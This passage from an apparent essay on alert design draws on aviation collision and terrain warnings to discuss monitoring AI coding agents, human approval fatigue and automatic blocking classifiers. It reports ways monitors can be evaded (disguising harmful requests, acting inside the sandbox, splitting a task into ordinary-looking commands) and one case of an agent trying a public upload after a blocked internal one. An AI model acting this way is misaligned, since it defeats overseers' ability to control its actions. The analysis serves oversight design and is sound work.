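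The cost rule can include this effect. Suppose that at the invented company each extra false alarm a day lowers the chance of a response to a true alert by 0.01 percentage points. With seven true alerts a day, one more daily false alarm causes 0.0007 more failures to respond each day. If each failure costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, this adds 0.7 × C_FA to the cost of every false alarm. Assuming that reviewers initially answer nearly all true alerts, the probability of harm that justifies an alert rises from 0.1% to about 0.17%.

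The problem remains even when a miss would do more harm, because the hidden harm of a false alarm rises with the harm of a miss. In this example, the probability needed to justify an alert never falls below about 0.07%, however severe the harm.

Responses can also stop altogether if people turn the alerts off, as the FAA did at Guam. IFATCA's *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2024) describes a European approach control unit that switched off its conflict alert because technicians could not adjust it to the local rules on how far apart aircraft must be. Vertical's *FAA notice returns attention to TAWS nuisance alerts* recounts a crash near Togiak, Alaska, involving an airline whose pilots routinely disabled alerts from the terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS). They did so because the system warned them whenever they came within 700 feet of the ground, although they could legally fly as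 low as 500 feet. The NTSB concluded that the crew had probably disabled the alerts before the aircraft hit a mountain ridge.

Forbidding people to turn alerts off would not make them pay attention. By 2006 the NTSB wanted the FAA to make MSAW alerts more noticeable, but wrote that this would not work unless the FAA also minimised false ones. It suggested separate settings for pilots flying visually and pilots flying on instruments, which would probably reduce false alarms for the first group and give the second more warning. This would avoid the usual trade-off between false alarms and warning time because the software would use information it had not used before.

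Supporters of early alerts can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that the response rate falls as low as 60%. In the example above, the monitor that flags 95% of harmful sessions does better than the other as long as reviewers act on more than 76% of its true alerts. Laboratory volunteers who couldn't check alarms often had response rates well below that, but the drop was much smaller when volunteers could check. A study led by Christopher Wickens found little sign that false alerts made working air traffic controllers less likely to respond.

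## The view that alerts should come in levels

Some alerts can interrupt the reviewer less than others, though the arguments for fewer alerts and for earlier ones both assume that all alerts interrupt equally. A monitor could add a line to a list when an agent first reads a password file, and sound an alarm only if the agent then opens an outside connection. The reviewer can check the list after finishing their current task, so nobody has stopped work if the agent turns out to be harmless.

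Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended graded alerts to the FAA because rare hazards make most alerts false, and they wanted each false alarm to be less disruptive. The most common situations would get the least noticeable alert. Controllers would rarely hear the loudest alert, so they would have less reason to turn it down.

Graded alerts keep information that an on-off alert loses. If a monitor scores sessions from 1 to 10 and alerts at 6 or above, a reviewer who sees only the alert can't tell a 6 from a 10. The table below shows the invented company's alerts sorted into three levels by score, with the monitor set to a 1% false-alarm rate and the same assumed bell curves as before.

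| Level | True alerts a day | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.3 | about 1 | 56% |
| Middle | 3.3 | about 100 | 3% |
| Lowest | 4.4 | about 9,900 | 0.04% |

With alert levels, the reviewer knows which two or so alerts a day to handle immediately, even though the monitor is no better at distinguishing harmful sessions from harmless ones.

### Three levels in the cockpit

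The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) is the US rule on cockpit alerts for large transport aircraft. It took effect in January 2011 and grades alerts by how soon the crew must notice them and how soon they must respond.

| Level | Crew awareness | Crew response | Colour | How the alert gets attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate | Immediate | Red | Through at least two senses |
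| Caution | Immediate | Later | Amber or yellow | Through at least two senses |
| Advisory | Needed, but not at once | Possibly later | Any except red or green | Usually by sight alone |

A caution and a warning both interrupt the crew, but they differ in what the crew must do next, so the rule treats awareness and response separately. A reviewer might likewise need to know immediately that an agent has gained access to a customer database, but have an hour to decide what to do about it.

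According to the FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), an advisory circular that explains how manufacturers can comply, most warnings combine a master light in front of each pilot with a written message and a sound or voice. When a danger leaves no time to read a message elsewhere in the cockpit, such as when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the FAA wants a dedicated tone or voice message, such as "pull up", along with a visual alert directly in front of each pilot. Cautions typically use the same elements as warnings, with their own colour and tone. Advisories appear where the crew looks from time to time, and the FAA recommends against giving them a master sound.

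The rule also limits the use of red, amber and yellow for anything other than alerts. The FAA was concerned that crews who saw these colours too often would become desensitised to them, take longer to interpret alerts and make more mistakes. It accepts exceptions where the colour conveys safety information, such as severe weather on a radar display. Green is unsuitable for advisories because it usually indicates normal conditions. A reviewer's screen that used red for overdue paperwork and failed software tests would risk desensitising reviewers in the same way.

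One objection to levels is that they give people more to learn. The circular limits this by using one tone for all master warnings, another for all master cautions, and fewer than ten distinct tones in total. Pilots learn what response each level requires, then read the message to find out what has gone wrong. The same colours apply to engines, navigation and every other system. If an AI company ran five monitors, each with its own meaning for "high", its reviewers would have far more to learn than if all five shared three levels.

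The level of an alert can also depend on circumstances. The FAA allows designers to move some alerts to a higher level in certain phases of flight, and to suppress an alert when the distraction could cause a hazard. An AI monitor could similarly raise a low-level alert for a database deleted from a test server and a high-level alert for one deleted from the server customers use.

### How TCAS moves from one level to the next

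TCAS bases its two alert levels mainly on the time until the aircraft are closest, which it calculates by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. For example, two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds until their closest approach. TCAS makes a similar calculation for height, and it raises an alert only if both results meet its criteria.

According to the FAA, the threshold for a traffic advisory, the lower level, ranges from 20 to 48 seconds depending on the aircraft's height. The threshold for a resolution advisory, the upper level, also depends on height.

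| Height of the aircraft | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 feet above ground | 20 seconds | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 feet above ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2,350 to 5,000 feet | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10,000 to 20,000 feet | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Above 20,000 feet | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

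The first alert therefore gives pilots 10 to 15 seconds to look for the other aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre. If the danger passes in that time, they don't have to change course.

Time alone isn't a safe measure when two aircraft close slowly. If one closes on another at 20 knots, they are only about 400 metres apart when 40 seconds remain. TCAS therefore also uses fixed distances. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, a traffic advisory can come at 0.75 nautical miles and a resolution advisory at 0.55, even at a low closing speed. An AI monitor that graded alerts only by urgency would have a similar weakness. An agent that copied one customer record an hour might never look urgent, so the monitor would also need a limit on the total copied.

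A top-level alert can also change while it is active. RASG-PA explains that TCAS re-evaluates a resolution advisory every second and can strengthen, reverse or weaken it. An initial advisory lasts at least five seconds, and TCAS waits at least ten seconds before weakening it. Similar minimum times would also help an AI monitor whose score hovered around a breakpoint, the boundary between two levels, because the same session could otherwise change level with every new command. Even a clear top level doesn't guarantee the right response, since some pilots ignore resolution advisories or do the opposite.

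Engineers can also replace the software that determines when to alert without changing the levels. ACAS Xa, the intended successor to TCAS, selects its alerts from a table optimised against a probabilistic model of air traffic. According to RASG-PA, it uses the same displays and range of resolution advisories, though their timing may differ from what pilots expect. European Union rules now let large aeroplanes carry either system.

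### Graded alerts for controllers

The standard Conflict Alert has no levels. Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed the following three-level version in 2007 and urged the FAA to build and test prototypes. The data block is the text beside each aircraft on the radar display.

| Level | Time until the aircraft come too close | What the controller should do | What the controller sees and hears |
|---|---|---|---|
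| 1. Notification | Long | Monitor the situation. A routine radio message about traffic is recommended, but an immediate instruction isn't necessary. | "CA" in red above the call sign, flashing slowly. No sound. |
| 2. Alert | Short | Give monitoring high priority. A routine traffic message is required; an urgent one and an immediate instruction are recommended. | "CA" above the call sign, with the whole data block red and flashing slowly. A slow, low-pitched tone. |
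| 3. Alarm | Almost none | Give the situation the highest priority. An urgent traffic message and an immediate instruction are required, preferably in urgent wording. | "CA" above the call sign, with the whole data block red and flashing fast. A fast, high-pitched tone. |

Unlike the cockpit rule, this scheme uses red at every level. Yellow wasn't available for the lower levels because controllers' displays already used yellow data blocks for other purposes. The levels differ in how much text turns red, how fast it flashes and what sound comes with it. This may be reasonable when colours are limited, but it makes red less useful as a sign of the most urgent cases.

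IFATCA describes two countries in the Americas where air traffic controllers already receive alerts in two stages. The first is an advisory about a conflict, which controllers can suppress to confirm that they are dealing with it. If their action isn't enough and the aircraft are about to come too close, a second alert activates, which controllers can't suppress until the aircraft are properly separated again. IFATCA gives no figures on whether this has improved responses.

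Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, proposed a broader scheme that ranks all of a controller's alerts by priority. They drew on interviews with former controllers and on 370 reports that aviation staff filed with a US safety reporting system between 2015 and 2020. Priority 1 is immediate danger that requires urgent intervention, such as two aircraft about to come dangerously close. Priority 2 is a risk of harm that will require intervention soon, such as a predicted conflict. Priority 3 is information that may require intervention, such as an alert about a conflict with an aircraft the controller isn't directing. Priority 4 is diagnostic and covers equipment faults such as a radar outage.

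The last category's rank is debatable. A radar failure can remove a safeguard from many aircraft at once, and a controller may need to know about it immediately. Reviewers may likewise need to know immediately when an AI monitor stops working, because they may take its silence to mean that all is well. A fault in a spare server could stay at the bottom of the list, but the loss of the only monitor on a group of agents should rank higher.

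### Urgency, severity and likelihood

Allendoerfer and colleagues graded their Conflict Alert by urgency, meaning the time left before the aircraft come too close. They considered this the natural choice because controllers' alerts are all meant to prevent the same kind of error. AI agents can cause harms as different as a deleted test file and a stolen private key, so severity matters more than urgency. OpenAI, for example, assigns severity levels to what its monitor flags.

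Ranking alerts by likelihood, the chance that the suspected harm is real or will occur, can give a different order from ranking them by severity. Suppose one agent has a 20% chance of deleting a test database, which would cost $500 to rebuild, and another has a 1% chance of leaking a key, which would cost $1,000,000. Multiplying chance by cost gives expected losses of $100 and $10,000, so the second alert deserves more attention overall. But if the database could be deleted within a minute and the second agent will have no outside connection until tomorrow, a reviewer should probably deal with the database first.

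These measures also require different things from the monitor. Grading by urgency requires predicting how soon an agent could cause harm, which is harder than projecting the paths of two aircraft. Grading by severity requires a ranking of possible harms and some information about what the agent can access. For example, a monitor can't correctly grade the deletion of a database without information about whether it held test data or a customer's data.

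Estimating likelihood requires past alerts with known outcomes. In an example from Allendoerfer and colleagues, the software projects that two aircraft will come too close in 75 seconds, but this happened in only 5% of similar cases. Its designers would need a large record of earlier alerts to establish that 5%. A suspicion score can't replace that record, since a score of 8 out of 10 doesn't mean an 80% chance of harm.

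The invented company could check its top level in about a month. At two or three alerts a day, reviewers would have about 70 outcomes by then, enough to tell whether roughly half the alerts were true. The lowest level would be much harder to check, because reviewers would have to read nearly 10,000 alerts to find four or five true ones.

Ruskin and colleagues suggest that showing how confident the software is in a particular situation may improve controllers' trust in it. This helps only if the stated confidence is accurate. If alerts marked "very likely" are true only one time in 20, reviewers will learn to discount the label.

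### Experiments on likelihood alerts

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested likelihood alerts on people doing two tasks at once. Participants' main task was tracking, but they also watched four numbers and judged whether the numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. Software showed them how likely a signal was, using colours or synthetic speech. The automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks. The likelihood levels could help participants divide their attention and gave them information they used to decide whether a signal was present.

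In the same experiment, Sorkin and colleagues found that likelihood alerts did not necessarily add to the demands on attention, which is relevant to the worry that levels give people more to process. Allendoerfer and colleagues note that the benefits were especially clear under high workload, when people are least able to investigate every alert.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared likelihood alerts with ordinary on-off alerts, again while participants did a second task. With likelihood alerts, participants trusted the system more, complied more with its alarms and performed better on both tasks. In some conditions they could also check alerts against the underlying data. Checking improved their decisions about alerts from either system, but it made them worse at the second task only when they had on-off alerts.

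That last result is the most relevant to AI monitoring, because a likelihood level helps reviewers decide which checks are worth their limited time. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, likewise describe research suggesting that three-level alarms could reduce the problems of on-off ones. They write that the extra information can guide people's responses and make their decisions more accurate.

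Researchers have tested grading by urgency too. Lee, Hoffman and Hayes (2004), whose work Allendoerfer and colleagues cite, compared graded collision warnings with single-stage ones in a driving simulator. Graded warnings gave drivers a larger safety margin and led to fewer inappropriate responses to nuisance warnings. Drivers also trusted them more.

These experiments support grading, but they don't show that people will keep reading a level that is almost always wrong. A laboratory study has to include real events fairly often to get enough responses to measure. In the invented company, only about one in 2,200 alerts at the lowest level is true. The experiments also don't measure how well a company's own monitor estimates likelihood. If its scores contain little information about harm, sorting alerts by score will mislead reviewers.

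### When people ignore the lower levels

Reviewers may come to ignore every alert below the top level. In the invented company, they would then miss 7.7 of the nine harmful sessions that the monitor flags each day. If they ignored only the lowest level, they would miss 4.4, the same number as if the company had raised the monitor's threshold instead.

Supporters of grading can reply that lower-level alerts are meant to wait, and that a delay does no harm if someone eventually reads them. That is plausible for the middle level, which would take reviewers about nine hours a day to read. The lowest level would take over 800 hours a day, so telling reviewers to pay more attention to it wouldn't work.

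A better reply is that the software can move an alert up when the evidence changes, even if no one read it at the lower level. The FAA's circular calls for something similar in the cockpit, where cautions that can develop into time-critical warnings should have matching alert elements.

Grading lets the company record weak suspicions without interrupting anyone, but recording them doesn't prevent harm by itself. Escalation works only if the harmful session produces more evidence in time. Some agents may do all their damage in one ambiguous step and stay at the lowest level. Grading offers little protection against them unless staff read a sample of the lowest-level sessions or another monitor examines those sessions.

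### When too much reaches the top level

The opposite problem arises when designers put too many events at the top level. Allendoerfer and colleagues point out that designers often build each system separately and decide how noticeable its alerts should be without considering everything else in the room. Fear of blame can also lead people to grade events too high. If an event graded as a caution ends in disaster, the grade looks careless afterwards, but few people will trace a slow response to some other alert back to an event graded too high.

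If the invented company moved all its middle-level alerts to the top level, reviewers would have to stop their other work immediately about 105 times a day instead of two or three, and the share of those alerts that were true would fall from 56% to 4%. The company would lose most of what it gained from grading its alerts.

The cockpit rule counters this by defining each level by the response it requires. An alert counts as a warning only if the crew must respond immediately, however serious the condition might become later. AI companies could use the same test and place an alert below the top level if a reviewer could safely finish their current task before acting on it. The FAA also asks manufacturers to document and evaluate how they rank alerts within each level and why, which makes it harder to promote an alert just to be safe.

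### Where to put the breakpoints

Allendoerfer and colleagues thought the main difficulty in grading alerts by urgency was setting the breakpoints between levels. Their table uses "long" and "short" instead of numbers of seconds. They wanted the FAA to base the breakpoints on how long people need for critical actions, such as recognising the alert and radioing the pilot.

IFATCA cites an FAA study that put the minimum time from the alert to the aircraft's response at 20 seconds. A top-level alert that gave a controller only 15 seconds would usually come too late. At low altitude, TCAS can wait until 15 seconds remain because its alert goes straight to the pilot.

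The same method would work for people who review AI alerts, though their response times would be longer. Suppose a reviewer takes two minutes to notice an alert, five to read the record and one to suspend the agent. The top-level alert must come at least eight minutes before the harm. If the reviewer could suspend the agent first and read the record afterwards, three minutes would be enough. But an agent can delete a database or send out a private key within seconds of the first clear sign that it will do so, and no breakpoint can give a person time to stop that.

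## The view that machines should act first and people should review afterwards

Only software can stop harm that an agent does within seconds. Even when people have time to review an action, software may have to decide whether to allow it if there are too many requests, because people who must approve hundreds of actions a day may stop reading the requests.

### An autopilot that flies the resolution advisory

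On most aircraft, the pilots fly the manoeuvre in a resolution advisory by hand. Airbus linked TCAS to the autopilot so that the aircraft could fly the manoeuvre itself. Airbus (2023) traces this change to a disaster in which TCAS and air traffic control gave different instructions and the people involved reacted inconsistently.

Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes the sequence. A traffic advisory, the lower level of alert, arms the function. If a resolution advisory follows, the autopilot aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the range that TCAS shows as safe. The manoeuvre starts within three to five seconds, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, an article from the aviation safety site SKYbrary. Once the danger has passed, the autopilot heads back towards the altitude the crew had selected, and the pilot chooses a mode that fits the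 controller's instructions. The crew can take over manually at any time. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, wanted every such system to allow this.

SESAR JU's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* (2011) describes a trial in Toulouse in which the automatic response cut the delay to at most four seconds, below the five seconds assumed in the design of TCAS. Crews seem to accept the function. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 aircraft and found that crews had left the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories.

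A related Airbus function acts on the lower alert, the traffic advisory. TCAS doesn't take into account that a climbing aircraft is about to level off, so it may issue a resolution advisory about traffic just above. If a traffic advisory comes near the end of a climb or descent, the autopilot reduces the aircraft's vertical speed early, which prevents the resolution advisory. An AI company could limit how fast an agent deletes files once a monitor raises a low-level alert. This would delay a harmless agent slightly and give a reviewer more time to stop a harmful one.

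### When pilots switched the automation off

Pritchett, Haga and Li (2016), in *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories*, put pilots in a flight simulator that could carry out resolution advisories automatically. Compliance appeared to improve overall, but pilots disengaged the automation in some of the situations where pilots had historically failed to follow advisories by hand.

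*Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) describes an earlier study in which pilots let the automation fly the manoeuvre in 83% of runs. They generally disconnected the automation when the advisory was confusing and contradicted the controller's instructions. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that compliance with advisories to climb through the other aircraft's altitude fell sharply, even though full compliance rose overall. An average can therefore improve while the hardest encounters stay as dangerous or become more so.

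Afterwards, some pilots also could not remember which autopilot modes they had been using, and the manoeuvre had in effect erased speed or altitude targets set by the controller. Pritchett, Haga and Li found that the autopilot's fallback mode could be wrong for returning to the controller's instructions. A reviewer who restarts a paused agent could have the same difficulty, so the pause notice should list the agent's task, the limits its user had set and any half-finished steps.

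### How often people approve an agent's requests

Until recently, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked its user by default before running a command or changing a file. When Anthropic first described auto mode, which hands these decisions to a classifier, it reported that users accepted 93% of the requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 97%. Users don't agree to everything, since they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

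A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a careful user would approve about that many requests if 97% of them were harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves even more, 99.1%.

Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. The testers caught only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

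The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking "approve". The experiment also measured only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is what one would expect if people were getting tired of being asked.

Some users avoid the requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In 31 reports, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

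People did much better in a smaller study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, some had a model review the actions, and some set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never". Participants who decided on each action blocked about 60% of the overreach and automatic review blocked about 54%, but the study was too small to establish a difference of that size. Standing rules blocked only about 40%, mainly because participants usually chose "ask" and then approved the action when asked.

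In Yan's study, the task involved only 18 decisions, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The tasks also differed in other ways, but the results fit the idea that people check requests well when there are few of them and a sizable share are bad. Real coding sessions are much more like Anthropic's experiment.

### Classifiers that decide instead

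Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. If it blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

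OpenAI's Auto-review judges only actions that would leave the sandbox, a restricted area where the coding agent can work freely. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. After four denials, the coding agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user, who would have been interrupted 720 times under manual approval.

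| System | Dangerous actions in the test | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 83% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 94% |
| Claude Code auto mode, after improvements | Attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research | 93% |
| OpenAI Auto-review | Invented actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 90% |
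| OpenAI Auto-review | Invented attacks using instructions hidden in what the agent reads | 99% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the 89% result still leaves 11% of dangerous actions unblocked. Anthropic found serious unintended harm in 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions, against 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval. But users choose their mode, so the difference may come partly from the kind of work they do in each.

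### Wrong blocks

A classifier that acts without waiting for a person will sometimes block harmless work. Developers can tolerate this if the agent recovers by itself, because the agent then retries once and no reviewer has to step in.

Under the cost rule, a monitor should act on many more sessions when a false alarm does less harm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a five-minute false alarm, the invented company's monitor should flag seven harmful sessions a day and 1,030 harmless ones. Now suppose the monitor blocks sessions itself, and a wrong block does only as much harm as losing five seconds of a person's time. A miss is then 60,000 times as bad as a wrong block, and the monitor should stop nine or ten of the harmful sessions a day and about 26,000 harmless ones. The wrong blocks do as much harm as losing 36 hours of a person's time a day, less than the 86 hours that reviewers would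 have spent on false alarms.

That saving depends on people not reading most of the blocks. Reading 26,000 blocks at five minutes each would take over 2,100 hours a day. Real products may block more often. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, had at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. At that rate, the invented company would have 100,000 sessions with a block each day. People can therefore review only a selection afterwards, such as repeated blocks and those involving private keys.

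A block also doesn't always end the attempt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another path after a refusal, which can feel like overreach if the user objected to the aim and not just the method. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked that attempt, but a less obvious workaround might have got through. The limit on repeated blocks is meant to catch an agent that keeps trying.

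### Practice and the cases left to people

Pilots who let the autopilot fly nearly every resolution advisory get little practice at flying one by hand. Airbus still wants crews to train both with the autopilot and by hand, because the automatic function may be missing or out of order, and it cites programmes that recommend collision-avoidance (TCAS) training at least once every three years. Reviewers of AI agents could similarly practise on recorded sessions.

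People who rely on automatic approval don't necessarily stop supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Their most common reason for interrupting was to supply technical context or corrections, so the figures are weak evidence of whether these users would notice a dangerous command.

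The cases that do reach people will tend to be harder. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) might not intend it to overwrite the project's history. A stranger reviewing the record later might not know what the user meant either, so the question should go to the user where possible. Someone who gets three such questions instead of 720 at least has time to think about them.

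### Whether an AI should judge an AI

A classifier built from a language model may share the weaknesses of the agent it checks. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that language models used as evaluators can favour outputs like their own. OpenAI found that an AI code reviewer could catch many serious faults with far less computation than writing the code took. But when the researchers cut the reviewer's computation, its performance fell faster on code written by models.

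Deliberate deception is a harder problem. Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they warn against relying on it to stop a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do the harm inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier, which removes one way to deceive it, but an agent could still split a harmful task into ordinary-looking commands.

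These are good reasons to have other safeguards besides the classifier, but they don't justify returning to approving every command by hand, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the openly dangerous commands.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used.

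The article doesn't require a person to approve every action beforehand. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, though, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. For other high-risk systems, a classifier that pauses an agent could comply with the article if a person can overrule it and has the time and information to do so. A reviewer who confirmed every block without reading it would show the bias the article warns about.

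These duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Annex III rules from their original date of 2 August 2026. Many coding agents will fall outside both groups.

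### Why a pause is easier to accept

Supporters of automatic action can answer several of these objections by having the software pause the agent instead of making a final decision. An autopilot has to choose a manoeuvre because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a wrong choice may be dangerous, but an agent can usually wait. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the agent carries on and the company has lost only time. If the agent was about to send a private key to a stranger, the pause prevents a leak that nobody could undo.

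Pausing an agent can also do harm. An agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and one fighting off a cyberattack may be needed immediately. The software should therefore pause the agent before a risky step begins, or bring the work to a safe stopping point first.

Perhaps few actions need to wait for a person. Anthropic ran its own model on a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, and it classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A company could hold the most dangerous of those until a person approves them and let reviewers check the rest later, when they could still undo most of them.

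A person gets to decide only if the classifier flags the action and triggers a pause. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A company could enforce that advice with a fixed rule that pauses every such change, even when the classifier does not flag it.

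## Whether nuisance alerts make air traffic controllers stop responding

The case for raising fewer alerts depends partly on the claim that false alarms make people slow to answer true ones. Laboratory volunteers behave this way when they can't check an alarm. Air traffic controllers can check an alert on the radar display, which shows whether two aircraft are converging. Their facilities also record the alerts, the aircraft's movements and the radio calls, so researchers can study how controllers respond to real alerts. Two teams did this in the late 2000s and gave the FAA opposite advice.

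### The accidents behind the question

In July 2006, the NTSB wrote to the FAA about 11 accidents since December 2002. In ten of them, an aircraft apparently flew into the ground or an obstacle while its pilots still had control. In the other, two small planes collided in mid-air near El Cajon, California, about three miles from the airport they had just left, killing three people. A Conflict Alert flashed on controllers' displays for the last 40 seconds before the collision, and its alarm sounded twice. An alarm can be heard in the background of a controller's radio call to one of the planes. All three controllers with the alert on their displays said they did not see or hear it.

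Two pilots died in a training plane near Julian, California, in 2004 after one of them followed an instruction meant for a plane with a similar call sign and descended towards mountains. A low-altitude alert (MSAW) appeared in front of a controller who had already passed the plane to another facility. He didn't call that facility, and he told investigators that he had no reason to think the descent was a problem. The two controllers then responsible for the plane didn't notice their own alert, which included a five-second alarm.

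Recordings suggested that the controllers in these cases were attentive and conscientious. When investigators asked why they had missed the alerts, controllers repeatedly mentioned the number of nuisance alarms. The NTSB wanted the FAA to make alerts more noticeable, reduce unwarranted minimum safe altitude warnings (MSAWs), check that alerts reach the controllers who can act on them, and train controllers on the terrain in their areas. It also suggested keeping an alarm sounding until the controller clicked on the aircraft.

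Controllers' statements after a fatal accident are weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect, since controllers have a reason to blame the equipment. They may also fail to respond for other reasons. The alarm usually stops after five seconds, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Allendoerfer and colleagues point out that three of the accidents happened within a few minutes of a handoff, when one controller passes an aircraft to the next. Each controller may then assume that the other will deal with an alert.

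Some of the accidents had little to do with ignored alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues wrote that in all 11, controllers had missed the alert or failed to act on it properly, but the cases described in the NTSB's letter are more varied. Its main examples of controllers not responding to a working alert are El Cajon, Julian and the near-crash on Guam in 2002. In Houston and Colorado, the warning came too late for the controller to help. A plane that crashed near Santa Barbara set off no alert at all, because its pilot was flying visually and hadn't asked for the service.

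### What controllers did after 785 alerts

FAA executives asked for a study of safety alerts after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006. Allendoerfer and colleagues collected records from five en route centres, which direct aircraft between airports, and 17 terminal facilities, which direct them near airports. Most of the records covered about a week, and together they contained 36,705 Conflict Alerts and 11,744 Minimum Safe Altitude Warnings (MSAWs).

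That was too many to study one by one, so the researchers mainly chose the hours and areas with the most alerts at each facility. This left 1,573 Conflict Alerts and 480 MSAWs. They had usable voice recordings for 607 Conflict Alerts and 178 MSAWs, but none from two of the terminal facilities. Analysts listened to the five minutes before and after each alert for any radio or phone message that dealt with the danger.

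| | Conflict Alert, en route | Conflict Alert, terminal | MSAW, en route | MSAW, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts with recordings | 231 | 376 | 46 | 132 |
| Alerts with no response | 62% | 44% | 91% | 61% |
| Aircraft on special flights, such as military or training | 52% | 43% | 85% | 13% |
| Alerts too short for a response to have ended them | 31% | 36% | 7% | 53% |
| Estimated share of alerts that were unnecessary | 87% | 81% | 97% | 87% |

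The figures on short alerts come from a different set of alerts, whose duration the researchers could measure. A response takes at least 20 seconds to change an aircraft's path, so if an alert ended after 12 seconds, either the danger had passed by itself or the controller had acted before the alert began.

The last row combines the alerts that controllers never responded to with those that came after the controller had already responded. Among aircraft that received a response, about two thirds received it before the alert (67% for Conflict Alerts and 68% for MSAWs). Controllers responded to 38% of en route Conflict Alerts, and two thirds of 38% is about 25%. Adding this to the 62% with no response gives 87%.

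That estimate is probably too high. Controllers sometimes told a pilot about nearby traffic before the alert and gave an instruction afterwards, which the alert may have prompted. The researchers also looked mostly at the hours with the most alerts, when nuisance alerts may have been unusually common. The 91% for en route MSAWs comes from 46 alerts, of which controllers responded to four.

When controllers first responded after a Conflict Alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for a message about traffic and 88 seconds for an instruction to change course, speed or altitude. After an MSAW, the median delay before an instruction was 38 seconds. Slow responses are one sign of a cry-wolf effect, but controllers may also wait to see how a situation develops. An instruction can create a new conflict with a third aircraft, whereas a message about traffic has little downside. When controllers responded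 to an aircraft in a Conflict Alert, they told the pilot about the traffic more than 90% of the time, but gave an instruction only about a third of the time.

### When no response is the right response

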